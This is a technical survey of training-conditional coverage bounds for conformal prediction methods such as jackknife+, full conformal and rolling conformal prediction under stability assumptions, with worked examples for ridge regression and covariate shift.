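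Liang and Barber proved their theorems only for intervals built from absolute residuals and left other scores as an open question. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) extends the asymptotic result for full conformal to general conformity scores, which measure how unusual an example is compared with a data set. The theorem requires that dropping one training example changes a new example's score by an amount that goes to zero in probability, and that the scores do not grow without limit. Then, for any fixed h > 0, the chance that miscoverage exceeds α by more than a given amount goes to zero.

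Amann's result also holds for all values of α at once. A user can therefore choose a coverage level after seeing the training data, so that the intervals have an acceptable width, and still have the guarantee. Liang and Barber's theorems assume that α is fixed in advance.

If the algorithm is stable and full conformal scores each example with a predictor fitted without that example, then full conformal has the same asymptotic training-conditional guarantee as the leave-one-out methods jackknife+ and even the plain jackknife.

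Guarantees for jackknife+ can also be proved without the exchangeable oracle. Liang and Barber describe parallel work by Nicolai Amann, Hannes Leeb and Lukas Steinberger, who proved finite-sample guarantees for the jackknife and jackknife+ under the same type of stability. Their proof shows that the leave-one-out residuals, taken together, behave predictably. It allows asymmetric algorithms but needs some mild assumptions about the distribution. The exchangeability argument requires symmetry, but it also extends to full conformal.

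### Replacing examples instead of adding them

Both finite-sample theorems also hold with swap-stability. For jackknife+, the proof redefines the algorithm on training sets larger than any the method uses. Liang and Barber found that this redefinition may not work for in-sample stability, so they changed the oracle for full conformal.

The new oracle never fits a predictor to more than n + 1 examples. To predict the response of example j, it fits a predictor to every subset of n + 1 examples that contains j and averages their predictions for j. With 500 training examples and 100 test points, there are far too many subsets to do this in practice, but the oracle is needed only for the proof. Its residuals are still exchangeable because it treats all n + m examples alike.

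Full conformal fits its predictor to one of these subsets. Any other subset that contains j differs from that one in at most m − 1 examples. Replacing fewer examples never gives a larger expected change, so the expected difference between the two resulting predictions for j is at most the in-sample swap-stability for m − 1 replacements. Averaging over the subsets can't increase the difference, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

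### Stability in probability

The theorems have another version for algorithms whose predictions rarely change by much. Suppose that adding m examples to n − 1 changes the prediction at a new point by more than ε with probability at most ν. For jackknife+ with inflation h = 2ε, Liang and Barber proved that

α(D) < α + 3√( log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m)) ) + 2∛(2ν)

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − ∛(2ν). For full conformal, the condition concerns the prediction for a training example when m − 1 examples join n + 1.

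The proof changes only in the step that applied Markov's inequality to a single pair of examples. That step now uses the fact that the two residuals can change by more than 2ε in total only if at least one changes by more than ε, which has probability at most 2ν. The expected change no longer matters and may be infinite.

For some algorithms, the improvement is very large. In the earlier example, where the prediction is the average of standard normal responses, suppose n = m = 8,300. Adding the m examples then changes the prediction by a normal amount with a standard deviation of about 0.0078. The probability of a change of more than 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.035, is less than eight in a million. With h = 0.07 and δ = 0.01, the excess is about 10 percentage points and the failure probability is about 5.5%. The version with the expected change would need an h of about 790 for the same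 guarantee, although the interval's half-width is only 1.64. That version uses Markov's inequality, which allows for rare, very large changes that a normal distribution practically rules out.

The nearest-neighbour rule gets no comparable improvement, because its predictions change rarely but by a large amount. With coin-flip labels of +1 or −1, adding m examples either leaves the prediction unchanged or moves it by 2, and it moves with probability m/(2(n + m)). The rule would need about 530 million training examples to get the same guarantee as in the previous example with m = 8,300.

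### Data that arrive in sequence

Liang and Barber's proofs rely on exchangeable examples and a symmetric algorithm. Neither assumption suits an algorithm that updates its predictor as data arrive, especially if the distribution changes over time. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use stability in place of symmetry. They assume independent examples whose distribution may shift suddenly or drift gradually. Their version of full conformal checks for such changes and updates its calibration data. They bound the sum, over time steps, of the expected distance between 1 − α and the coverage given all past data. Unlike the one-sided theorems, this bound also limits overcoverage.

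Cheng and colleagues proved a stability theorem for rolling conformal prediction, which computes each example's residual with a predictor fitted only to earlier examples. They assume that comparisons between scores are stable once the first m examples have arrived, up to a probability ν. With probability at least 1 − δ − ∛ν,

α(D) ≤ α(n + 1)/(n − m + 2) + √( log(1/δ) / (2(n − m + 2)) ) + 2∛ν.

m should be small compared with n, because it counts the early examples before the predictor becomes stable. With n = 10,000, m = 1,000, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10⁻⁶, the bound on miscoverage is about 0.14. Without the stability assumption, the bound for the same method never falls below 2α, here 0.2, however large n is. The theorem has no inflation, because it assumes that the comparisons themselves are stable instead of deriving this from the stability of the predictions.

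## Are wider intervals, or stability itself, necessary?

Liang and Barber's coverage theorems widen the interval by an inflation h and assume stable predictions. Together these conditions are sufficient for training-conditional coverage, but either may be needed only for the proof. A condition is necessary only if coverage fails whenever the condition does.

### Jackknife+ without inflation

Jackknife+ does not need inflation if the responses are spread out enough. Liang and Barber assume that the response has a density given the features. Let ρ be the peak of that density, averaged over the features. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the peak is about 0.4/σ, so ρ is 0.40 in the running example. Their proof compares the interval with its inflated version:

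1. Inflation adds a strip of length h at each end, or 2h in total.
2. A new response falls into one of these strips with probability at most 2hρ.
3. For every training set, the miscoverage of the original interval is therefore at most 2hρ higher than that of the inflated one, and the inflated theorem bounds the latter.
4. Since the user no longer widens anything, h is just a number in the proof. A small h makes the stability term 2∛(2β/h) large, and a large h makes 2hρ large. Setting h = (2β/ρ³)^(1/4) makes both equal to 2(2ρβ)^(1/4).

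With probability at least 1 − 3δ − (2ρβ)^(1/4), the ordinary jackknife+ interval then satisfies

α(D) < α + 3√( log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m)) ) + 4(2ρβ)^(1/4).

This bound is weaker than the one with inflation. For the average of a million standard normal responses, it limits miscoverage to 0.49, compared with 0.37 for h = 0.1. Part of the loss comes from using the peak density in step 2, since the density at the ends of the interval, ±1.64, is only about a quarter of the peak.

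The result doesn't apply to counts or class labels, which have no density. It can also fail to help when the noise almost disappears for some feature values, because ρ may then be infinite.

### Why the same step fails for full conformal

Inflating a full conformal set can add much more than 2h to its length. In least squares, including the candidate pair (x, y) in the training set pulls the fit towards y. If the new example has leverage ℓ, its residual is 1 − ℓ times the distance between y and the original prediction. If we hold the acceptance threshold fixed, inflation therefore adds h/(1 − ℓ) at each end, which is 1.33h for a leverage of 0.25 and 1,000h for 0.999.

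Liang and Barber note that the added length could be arbitrarily large, and think a bounded density is probably not sufficient. Another version of the clock algorithm shows that it isn't. At each training point, the algorithm predicts that point's own response, minus 0.000001 if the hand is in the bad arc. It predicts 0 everywhere else. Adding examples changes the predictions at training points by at most 0.000001, so in-sample stability is excellent.

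For nearly 5% of training sets, the new example's residual is 0.000001 for every candidate value, while at least 451 training residuals are zero. Full conformal then returns the empty set. With an inflation of 0.000001, it would return the whole number line. The failure occurs whatever the distribution of the responses, so no assumption about their density can prevent it.

### Results for the plain jackknife

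The plain jackknife dates to the 1950s, but Barber and colleagues remark that relatively little was known about its theory until Lukas Steinberger and Hannes Leeb studied it under stability assumptions. In *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2023), they proved that if omitting examples barely changes the predictions, the coverage of cross-validation intervals given the training set is close to the target. Their result is asymptotic and requires the response to have a density given the features, but it allows the number of features to grow with n.

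With Nicolai Amann, they removed the density requirement in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, at the price of a small inflation. The jackknife uses the distribution of the n leave-one-out errors, F̂, to estimate the distribution of the error on a new example with the training set fixed, F. To compare the two, the three authors define the Lévy gauge, the smallest ε for which

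F(t − h) − ε ≤ F̂(t) ≤ F(t + h) + ε for every t.

The gauge ε is the vertical gap that remains after allowing a sideways shift of up to h. The jackknife interval inflated by h covers at least 1 − α − 2ε of new responses, because each end can reduce coverage by at most ε.

This approach needs no imagined test points, and so no m. For a symmetric algorithm with predictor f and one-point stability β = β_out(1, n−1), it gives

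P( α(D) ≥ α + 2ε ) ≤ ( E|Y − f(X)|/n + (5 + 1/n)β ) / (hε²).

For an asymmetric algorithm, the change from leaving out one example, averaged over all n examples, replaces β. The bound also holds for all coverage levels at once. When the predictor is the average of a million standard normal responses and h = 0.1, it limits miscoverage to 0.14, while Liang and Barber's bound for jackknife+ is 0.37 with the same failure probability of about 13%. However, it requires a limit on either the mean size of the prediction errors, as here, or the probability of large errors.

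A second inequality shows that the jackknife and jackknife+ have nearly the same coverage for stable algorithms, so these results also apply to jackknife+. Neither interval is always shorter. The jackknife+ interval is never longer than the jackknife interval if the algorithm predicts the largest response in its training set, and never shorter if it predicts minus that value.

Amann, Leeb and Steinberger also point out that Liang and Barber's asymptotic theorem for jackknife+ keeps the data distribution fixed as n grows, which rules out a growing number of features. The theorem's proof adds m examples to the training set, and one-point stability at size n does not control what happens at larger sizes. For example, if the features reveal n, an algorithm can predict 0 when trained on at most n examples and a large number when trained on more. Amann, Leeb and Steinberger reach the same conclusion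 without fixing the distribution, so only Liang and Barber's proof needs that assumption. Liang and Barber's finite-sample theorem with swap-stability also avoids the problem, because replacing examples does not change the size of the training set.

An inflated interval may cover more than intended. Users can check for this by widening the original interval's limits by 2h on each side and computing the share of leave-one-out errors that fall inside them. In large samples, the coverage of the inflated jackknife interval is at most about this share. If the share is 91% for a 90% interval, coverage is at most slightly above the target, but if it is 99%, many errors lie close to the original limits and coverage may be well above 90%.

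### Full conformal sets that reach the target from both sides

Full conformal prediction does not need inflation if the density condition applies to the conformity score instead of the response. Amann requires that, with the training set fixed, the score of a new example has a density whose maximum stays bounded as n grows. The memorising clock algorithm violates this condition because its residuals take only two values. In least squares, a leverage close to 1 squeezes the residuals together, which makes their density very high.

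If the scores are also stable and stay bounded, α(D) converges to α for the uninflated set. Stability keeps the acceptance threshold near a fixed quantile of the score distribution, and the bounded density means few new scores lie close to that threshold. Coverage therefore can't be far above the target either.

Amann also gives a finite-sample bound on the inflated set's miscoverage, based on the expected change in a new example's score when we replace one training example. In the same setting with a million normal responses, the bound is about 0.23.

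Stability also makes it possible to approximate full conformal prediction with less computation. Amann's shortcut calculates the training scores only once, without the new example, and uses their 1 − α quantile as a fixed threshold, so only the new example's score depends on the candidate value.

For least squares and ridge regression, this requires no refits. In the running example, the 90% quantile of the training residuals is about 1.42, which is too small a half-width for new responses. The shortcut divides it by 1 − ℓ, about 0.75 on average, and gets 1.90, the correct value for a predictor fitted to all 500 examples.

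For other algorithms, the shortcut can find the endpoints by repeatedly halving the search range if the new example's residual first falls and then rises as the candidate value increases. Searching between −1,024 and 1,024 to within 0.001 takes at most 82 refits per new example.

Unlike full conformal prediction, the shortcut treats the new example differently from the training examples, so it has no marginal guarantee for unstable algorithms. Amann proved that the two methods have the same asymptotic training-conditional guarantees when the scores are stable.

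### Does coverage require stability?

Amann, Leeb and Steinberger examined whether the jackknife's two assumptions are necessary. The first is that prediction errors are bounded in probability, meaning that for any share below 100%, some fixed limit contains at least that share of errors at every n. Suppose a method has the right average coverage and its intervals always contain the prediction. If the assumption fails, the expected length of these intervals at high coverage levels becomes arbitrarily large for some values of n. Useful intervals around the prediction therefore require this assumption.

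For stability, they consider symmetric algorithms whose predictions have bounded moments of some order above two. Such an algorithm is stable exactly when two things happen as n grows:

- The variance of the prediction at a new point changes by less and less when one example joins the training set.
- The drift goes to zero in mean square. Drift is the expected change in the prediction when one example joins the training set, given the other examples and the new point's features.

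If the responses have bounded moments as well and the drift vanishes, the inflated jackknife reaches its target at all levels if and only if the variance stabilizes. If the average drift over all training sets does not vanish, the jackknife fails. The remaining case is drift that persists for individual training sets but averages to zero across them.

A randomised algorithm shows that the jackknife can succeed in this remaining case. At each point it predicts +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it redraws these predictions independently for every fit. Leaving out one example changes half of the predictions by 2, however large n is. But the leave-one-out errors are independent draws from the same distribution as new errors, so for large n the jackknife's coverage is close to the target for nearly every training set. The same is true of full conformal. With standard normal responses, jackknife+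 has coverage of about 99.6%, because its leave-one-out predictions for a new example differ and its interval spans them.

Stability is therefore not necessary for any of the three methods. The original clock algorithms do so much damage because their errors are coordinated across all new examples.

Jackknife+ also maintains coverage under a kind of instability that makes the jackknife fail. Suppose an algorithm predicts 0 when trained on an odd number of examples and 10 when trained on an even number, and the responses are standard normal. With 500 examples, every leave-one-out prediction is 0, and 90% of the leave-one-out residuals are below about 1.64. The full predictor predicts 10, so the jackknife interval is 10 ± 1.64, which contains almost none of the responses. The jackknife+ interval is about 0 ± 1.64, which contains 90% of them. Jackknife+ requires only swap-stability, and this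 algorithm is perfectly swap-stable.

### Rolling conformal prediction with and without stability

Split conformal, CV+ and rolling conformal prediction all have training-conditional guarantees for any algorithm. Rolling conformal prediction scores each example before training on it. Cheng and colleagues proved that its average coverage is at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data and any training procedure. They also showed that this bound can't be improved without further assumptions, since coverage can converge to any value above 1 − 2α.

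Rolling conformal prediction's coverage can fall short of its target by almost the full α. With a 90% target, suppose a fixed 19% of examples always get the highest scores, but training keeps reshuffling their order. At each step, a new example from this group outranks the old example with a probability between 81% and 100%, which averages 90.5% across steps. Rolling conformal prediction rejects a new example that outranks about 90% or more of the old ones. With enough data, it therefore rejects nearly the whole group, and coverage falls to about 81%. Unlike the clock algorithm's failures, this happens for almost every training set.

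Stability rules out such reshuffling. Let ν be the probability that the current predictor ranks two random examples differently from a fixed reference predictor, averaged over steps m to n. For independent examples, Cheng and colleagues proved that average coverage is at least

1 − α(n + 1)/(n − m + 2) − 2√ν,

and, if the reference scores have no ties, at most

1 − α + 2√ν + ((1 − α)(m − 1) + 1)/(n − m + 2).

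With n = 100,000, m = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ν = 10⁻⁶, coverage is between 89.7% and 91.1%. In the reshuffling example, two random examples both belong to the group 3.6% of the time and change order in half of those cases, so ν is about 1.8% and the lower bound on coverage is only about 63%.

A bounded density again replaces inflation, because it makes near-ties between scores rare. If the reference score's density is at most b and the scores differ from it by s on average, then ν is at most 4√(2bs). This is a demanding way to establish stability. If b = 0.4, s must be below 10⁻⁹ to bring ν down to 10⁻⁴, and a ν of that size still reduces coverage by two percentage points.

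In practice, coverage can be much better than these bounds suggest. Cheng and colleagues simulated least squares with 200 features on 100 streams of 40,000 examples each. Average coverage was very close to the target, even though each stream passed through the unstable stage where the number of examples roughly equals the number of features.

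## What does uniform stability add to coverage bounds?

Liang and Barber's theorems assume that predictions are stable on average. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* instead assumes worst-case stability. With two further assumptions, this gives bounds for jackknife+, CV+ and full conformal without inflating the prediction sets. The excess miscoverage in these bounds shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for split conformal. A month later, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) extended their bounds to new examples whose features have a different distribution, in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*. A later, reviewed version of that paper restates the original bounds unchanged.

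### Three assumptions

The predictor has p parameters, collected in a vector θ, and f_θ is the function they define.

1. Predictions have uniform stability constant u, because removing any one training example changes them by at most u/2.
2. Parameters and predictions control each other. There are constants κ₁ > 0 and κ₂ such that, for any two parameter vectors θ and θ′, the largest difference between f_θ(x) and f_θ′(x) over all x is at least κ₁ times and at most κ₂ times the largest difference between matching entries of θ and θ′. Such a model is called bi-Lipschitz.
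3. Residuals have a bounded density. Let θ̄ be the fitted parameter vector averaged over all possible training sets. The residual |Y − f_θ̄(X)| of a new example has a density of at most L.

For jackknife+, with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

α(D) ≤ α + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ) + 2Lu(κ₂/κ₁)( 1 + √( n log(2p/δ′) / 2 ) ).

Here u is the stability constant for n − 1 examples. The first square root is sampling error. The last term comes from instability and is of order u√n. It shrinks like 1/√n if u is of order 1/n, but does not shrink if u is of order 1/√n.

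### One fixed function in place of n predictors

The proof compares all n leave-one-out predictors with the single function f_θ̄:

1. Replacing one example changes any prediction by at most u, so by the second assumption it changes each parameter by at most u/κ₁.
2. By McDiarmid's inequality, all p parameters of one leave-one-out fit are then within (u/κ₁)√(n log(2p/δ′)/2) of their means, with probability at least 1 − δ′.
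3. The training sets of any two leave-one-out fits differ in one example, so the parameters of the other fits are at most u/κ₁ further away.
4. Multiplying by κ₂ turns this back into a statement about predictions. At every point, all n predictors are within t = u(κ₂/κ₁)(1 + √(n log(2p/δ′)/2)) of f_θ̄.
5. The function f_θ̄ does not depend on the training data, so its residuals on the n training examples are independent. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, their observed frequencies are within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ.
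6. Jackknife+ compares the new example's residual with each training example's residual. Switching to f_θ̄ changes each of the two by at most t, which can matter only if the new residual lies within 2t of the threshold. Because the density is at most L, this adds at most 2tL to the miscoverage.

Steps 5 and 6 resemble Vovk's proof for split conformal, with f_θ̄ in the role of the predictor fitted to separate data.

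For example, suppose an algorithm predicts the average response, and responses are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The average is the only parameter, so p, κ₁ and κ₂ are all 1. L is also 1, and u is 2/(n − 1). With a million examples and δ = δ′ = 0.01, the excess is 0.8 percentage points. Keeping the excess to 5 points takes about 27,000 examples, while Vovk's bound for split conformal requires 782 held-out examples at the same 2% failure probability.

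### Full conformal and CV+

For full conformal, the last term becomes

L( u′ + u(κ₂/κ₁)√( 2n log(2p/δ′) ) ),

where u is now the constant for n examples and u′ the one for n + 1. The proof first replaces the predictor fitted with the candidate pair by the predictor fitted without it. This changes each of the two residuals in a comparison by at most u′/2. The rest is the same as for jackknife+.

Under in-sample stability, a bounded density was not enough to give full conformal a training-conditional coverage guarantee, because an algorithm can memorise its training responses. Uniform stability rules this out because it limits how much adding one example can change a prediction. If an algorithm predicts 0 at a new point but reproduces the response once the point joins the training set, its prediction changes by the full size of the response.

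However, if predictions barely change even at the added example, simple intervals built from the training residuals are nearly valid too. So the bounds are informative only where conformal methods are hardly needed. In the running example, removing a training example changes the prediction at that example by 0.23 on average. Even if 0.23 were the worst case, u would be 0.46 and u√n about 10.

The CV+ bound multiplies the whole instability term by the number of examples per fold, m. Pournaderi and Xiang describe the bound as suitable when m/n goes to zero, but if u is of order 1/n, the term is of order m/√n, so m has to be much smaller than √n. We can avoid the factor m because fold size matters only in step 3, where two training sets now differ in m examples. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to each of the K fits separately makes that step unnecessary and replaces p by pK inside the logarithm.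 For the average of 10,000 responses with 20 folds and δ′ = 0.01, the term falls from 34 to 0.09. The bound on miscoverage is then about 0.20, compared with 0.37 from Bian and Barber's bound, which holds for any algorithm.

### The cost of working with parameters

In a linear model with features of length at most b, two coefficient vectors that differ by v give predictions that differ by at most b times the length of v. That length is between the largest entry of v and √p times that entry, so κ₂/κ₁ is √p. The instability term is then of the order √(p log p/n) when u is of the order 1/n. With 100 coefficients instead of one, and the same u and L, the term is about 14 times as large, and offsetting the increase takes about 190 times as many examples. Pournaderi and Xiang inserted the uniform stability constant of ridge regression into Liang and Barber's theorem and got a bound that does not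 depend on p but shrinks only like n^(−1/5).

The second assumption also excludes many models. If the features are unbounded, as in the running example, a small change in a coefficient can change some predictions by an arbitrarily large amount, so no finite κ₂ exists. If two different parameter vectors give the same function, κ₁ must be zero, as in linear regression when one feature duplicates another and only the sum of their coefficients affects the prediction.

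A neural network's parameters can also change when its predictions don't. In a network that computes max(0, ax) + max(0, bx), the parameters (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the function |x|. Suppose the training data determine which of the two the algorithm returns. The predictions never change, so u is zero, but each parameter can change by 2. If each outcome is equally likely, the average parameters are (0, 0), which give a network that predicts 0 everywhere. The fixed function in the proof is then far from the fitted ones. Overparameterised networks have many more sets of parameters that give the same function.

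Pournaderi and Xiang verified the first two assumptions only for ridge regression. They conjecture that truncated versions of kernel regression, which fits smooth functions with a penalty on their roughness, also satisfy both assumptions.

The proofs for jackknife+ and full conformal don't need the parameters, though. We can apply McDiarmid's inequality directly to the prediction at a fixed point, which changes by at most u when we replace one example. The leave-one-out fit for example i is trained without that example, so its prediction there is within about u√(n log(n/δ′)) of the average prediction at that point. This bound holds for all n training examples at once, and for all but a tiny share of new examples. The average prediction is again a fixed function, and the proof continues as before with log n in place of p log p. For full conformal, we first replace example i with a fresh draw,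 which changes the prediction by at most another u.

In their 2026 analysis of data streams, Liang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for full conformal. They assume that the response has a density of at most L₁ given the features, and that replacing one of n training examples changes any prediction by at most L₂/n. With L = L₁L₂ and independent draws from one distribution, the bound is

|α(D) − α| ≤ 52L√( log(45n/δ) / n ) + 25√( log(40/δ) / n )

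with probability at least 1 − δ. It contains no p, limits overcoverage as well as undercoverage, and does not require a symmetric algorithm. The constants are large, however. For linear models with a million examples, its first term is smaller than Pournaderi and Xiang's instability term only if there are more than about 600 coefficients.

| Bound | Method | Widening | Miscoverage at most | Failure probability |
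|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vovk | Split conformal | none | 0.102 | 2% |
| Pournaderi and Xiang | Jackknife+ | none | 0.108 | 2% |
| Liang and Barber | Jackknife+ | 6% | 0.37 | 13% |
| Liang and colleagues | Full conformal | none | 0.41 | 2% |

The table is for a predictor that outputs the average of a million responses spread evenly between −1 and 1. The coverage target is 90%, and split conformal uses half the data for training and half for calibration.

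The rate of 1/√n is close to the best possible when coverage should be neither too low nor too high. Liang and colleagues proved that for any method whose prediction sets consist of at most n intervals, there is a distribution for which coverage given the training set differs from the target by at least the order of 1/√n on average, up to logarithmic factors. The limit on the number of intervals excludes sets that come close to the target without using any data. For example, if responses lie between 0 and 1, we can cut that range into a thousand slices and keep the first 90% of each, which covers about 90% of responses for any smooth density.

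### When the features of new examples have a different distribution

Under covariate shift, new examples have a different feature distribution from the training examples, but the distribution of the response given the features stays the same. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for this by weighting each example's residual in proportion to the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the example's features are among new examples than training examples. If we know this ratio, weighting restores average coverage.

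Weighting to correct for a shift in the features also makes coverage vary more between training sets, because it effectively discards data. If the ratio of the new feature density to the old is 3 on a third of the old distribution and 0 elsewhere, only about 167 of 500 held-out residuals count. Pournaderi and Xiang tested weighting with an 80% coverage target on four data sets, covering wine quality, abalone, concrete strength and power plants. They created a shift by resampling and found that the distribution of coverage given the training set had heavier tails than for the ordinary methods without a shift.

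Suppose the ratio never exceeds B. For weighted split conformal with any algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

α(D) ≤ α + B√( 2 log(4/δ) / n₁ ) + 2C√( B/n₁ ),

where C is a constant whose value the paper does not give. For B = 3, 500 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the middle term alone is 0.40. This is pessimistic in the example above, where Vovk's bound with 167 residuals gives an excess of about 0.09.

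Pournaderi and Xiang proved the bound by extending the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to weighted frequencies. Replacing one example changes a weighted frequency by at most B/n₁ before normalisation, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. Hoeffding's inequality controls the sum of the weights.

For jackknife+ and full conformal, the sampling error has the same form with n in place of n₁. The instability term is unchanged, except that L now bounds the density of the residuals under the new distribution. Uniform stability helps here because it holds at every test point, whatever the distribution, whereas the average change in a prediction can be up to B times as large under the new distribution as under the old one.

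If only the mean square of the ratio is bounded, the excess grows like 1/δ instead of √(log(1/δ)). In practice, users also have to estimate the ratio, and according to Pournaderi and Xiang, estimating it adds at most twice the total absolute error in the ratios, divided by the sum of the estimated ratios. If the estimates average 1 and are off by 0.05 on average, this could add up to 10 percentage points.

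### Full conformal prediction on a data stream

Liang and colleagues also allow the relationship between the features and the response to change. Their online version of full conformal processes examples in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on. In each round, it trains on all earlier data plus the candidate pair, and takes its threshold from the residuals of the previous round. If the number of covered responses since any point in the round strays too far from the expected number, the algorithm treats this as a change in distribution and starts again with short rounds.

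As in their bound for a fixed training set, the stability condition is that replacing one of n training examples changes any prediction by at most L₂/n, for every n. This condition only compares training sets of the same size, so the predictor can keep adapting as data arrive. Liang and Barber's condition requires the predictor to stabilize as more examples are added, which is undesirable when the distribution drifts.

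Regret is the expected coverage error given all past data, added up over T time steps. If the distribution changes abruptly N times, regret is at most of the order

√( (N + L + 1)T ),

up to logarithmic factors. For gradual drift, the bound is of the order √((L + 1)T) + V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V adds up the total variation distances between successive distributions (the largest differences in the probability they give to any event). With T = 10,000, two abrupt changes and L = 1, the first formula gives 200, or 2 percentage points per step.

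The logarithmic factors make the theorem's threshold for detecting a change very large. The algorithm divides the deviation in the number of covered responses by the square root of the number of steps and compares the result with this threshold, which is 10 log³(40τ) for a round that starts at step τ. With a 90% coverage target, the result could not reach the threshold in the first billion steps even if every interval missed. Liang and colleagues used a threshold of 4 in their simulations.

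They give three examples of stable algorithms, all with predictions that change smoothly with the parameters. The clearest is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example, using a step size of γ/i for the i-th. Suppose every update pulls any two parameter vectors together at a rate of at least μ. Replacing the i-th example initially changes the parameters by an amount of order 1/i, and each later step j multiplies the difference by about 1 − γμ/j. After n steps, the remaining effect is at most of order 1/n if γ is greater than 3/μ. Plain least squares doesn't satisfy the condition on updates, because a single example constrains the coefficients in only one direction. Adding a ridge penalty to each example's loss solves this.

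The other two examples are minimising an average loss over a bounded set of parameters, and an online form of least squares. In both, the expected loss must be strongly convex, but the loss on each data point need not be. Their stability bounds hold only with high probability, and the bound for online least squares is of the order log³n/n. The regret theorem assumes stability for every data set, so as stated it covers only the first example and not these two.

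The simulations also go beyond what the theorem covers. They use stochastic gradient descent to train a linear model on 10 normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, features, with step sizes that shrink like 1/√t instead of 1/t. Over 10,000 time steps with two abrupt shifts in the features, this method still gave narrower intervals than a fixed ridge predictor, and its coverage stayed close to 90% after fluctuating early on.

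## How stable is ridge regression, and how tight are its bounds?

*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* describes (m,n)-stability as "not well-understood in a practical sense yet". Ridge regression is a good test case because we can bound both its (m,n)-stability and its uniform stability by hand and substitute the bounds into the coverage theorems. We assume that feature vectors have length at most b and that responses lie between −B and B. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector.

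### The effect of one example

The penalty makes the objective J strongly convex. If w is the minimiser, any other coefficient vector v satisfies J(v) ≥ J(w) + λ‖v − w‖². This limits how far the minimiser can move when we replace one of n examples:

1. Let J′ be the new objective, w′ its minimiser and d the distance between w and w′. Strong convexity gives J(w′) − J(w) ≥ λd² and J′(w) − J′(w′) ≥ λd².
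2. When we add these inequalities, the penalties and the n − 1 shared examples cancel. What remains on the left is 1/n times two differences in squared error, one for the old example and one for its replacement.
3. Let σ be the steepest slope of the squared error as a function of the prediction. Moving from w to w′ changes a prediction by at most bd, so each difference is at most σbd. Therefore 2λd² ≤ 2σbd/n, and d ≤ σb/(λn).
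4. Any prediction changes by at most bd, which is at most σb²/(λn).
5. The slope of the squared error is twice the residual. The zero vector has an objective of at most B², so λ‖w‖² ≤ B² and predictions are at most bB/√λ in absolute value. We can therefore take σ = 2B(1 + b/√λ).

The uniform stability constant for predictions is then at most

u = (2b²B/(λn))·(1 + b/√λ).

If b, B and λ are all 1, this is 4/n. The argument is essentially Bousquet and Elisseeff's for regularised regression with any convex loss.

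For ridge regression, Pournaderi and Xiang instead use 16b²B²/(λn), which they cite from Bousquet and Elisseeff. The ratio b²/λ has no units, so this constant has the units of B², a squared response, rather than those of a prediction. It bounds the change in the squared error, but the coverage theorem requires a bound on the change in the prediction.

The constant 16 comes from a bound by Bousquet and Elisseeff. For responses between 0 and B, they show that removing an example changes the squared error by at most 2b²B²/(λn). Widening the range to 2B multiplies this bound by four, and replacing an example instead of removing it doubles the result, which gives 16. Their derivation takes the slope of the squared error to be at most 2B, which is correct only if predictions stay within the range of the responses. Ridge regression doesn't guarantee this when λ is small.

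The cited constant can be too small as well as too large. Suppose there is a single feature that always equals 1, and λ = 1. Ridge regression then predicts half the average response, so replacing a response of B with −B changes the prediction by B/n. For B = 0.01 this change is 0.01/n, but the cited formula gives 0.0016/n. For B = 1 the formula gives 16/n, four times the bound derived above. The mistake affects any number calculated from the coverage bound, but not how the bound scales with n.

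### The effect of m examples

The strong convexity argument also works when we add m examples to a training set of n. It bounds the change in any prediction by σb²m/(λ(n + m)), which is 4m/(n + m) when b, B and λ are 1. The chaining bound, which adds up the effects of single examples, is also of order m/n.

Liang and Barber proved a bound for random data that grows more slowly with m. Both β_out and β_in are at most

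(2b²B/λ)·(1 + b²/λ)·(m/(n + m))·(1/√m + 1/√n),

which is of order √m/n when m is at most n. The proof uses the fact that ridge regression depends on the data only through two averages:

1. Let S be the average of the feature vector times the response, and let Σ be the average of the matrices xxᵀ. The ridge coefficients are (Σ + λI)⁻¹S.
2. Adding m examples moves each average a fraction m/(n + m) of the way from its value on the old examples to its value on the new ones.
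3. The old and new values estimate the same expectation, so they are close together. For S, the expected distance is at most 2bB(1/√m + 1/√n), and for Σ it is at most 2b²(1/√m + 1/√n).
4. The inverse matrix can stretch a vector by at most 1/λ. The change in S therefore moves the coefficients by at most 1/λ times its own size. The change in Σ also alters the inverse, which adds a term with 1/λ².
5. Multiplying by b turns the change in the coefficients into a change in the prediction.

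The effects of the new examples partly cancel in step 3, as they did for the mean of coin flips. With n = 10,000, m = 100, and b, B and λ all equal to 1, chaining gives a bound of 0.040, and the bound for random data is 0.0044. If the responses are coin flips of ±1 and the only feature always equals 1, the actual expected change is about 0.0004.

Some of the remaining gap is easy to close. The root-mean-square size of a feature vector times its response is at most bB, so the factor 2 in step 3 is unnecessary. The old and new averages are also independent, so we can add their variances instead of their standard deviations. Finally, ridge coefficients never have length above B/(2√λ). Together these changes give

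β ≤ (b²B/λ)·(1 + b/(2√λ))·√(m/(n(n + m))),

which is 0.0015 in the same example.

### From stability to coverage

In Liang and Barber's theorem for inflated jackknife+, a larger m reduces the sampling term but increases the stability term, 2∛(2β/h). For a fixed h, the excess at the best m shrinks like n^(−1/5) if β is of order m/n, and like n^(−1/4) if β is of order √m/n, as with the nearest-neighbour rule and the average response. Pournaderi and Xiang found the first rate for ridge regression with the chaining bound. The second follows from the bound for random data, although neither paper works it out.

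Both rates are slower than the √(p log p/n) that uniform stability gives, but they don't depend on the number of features, p.

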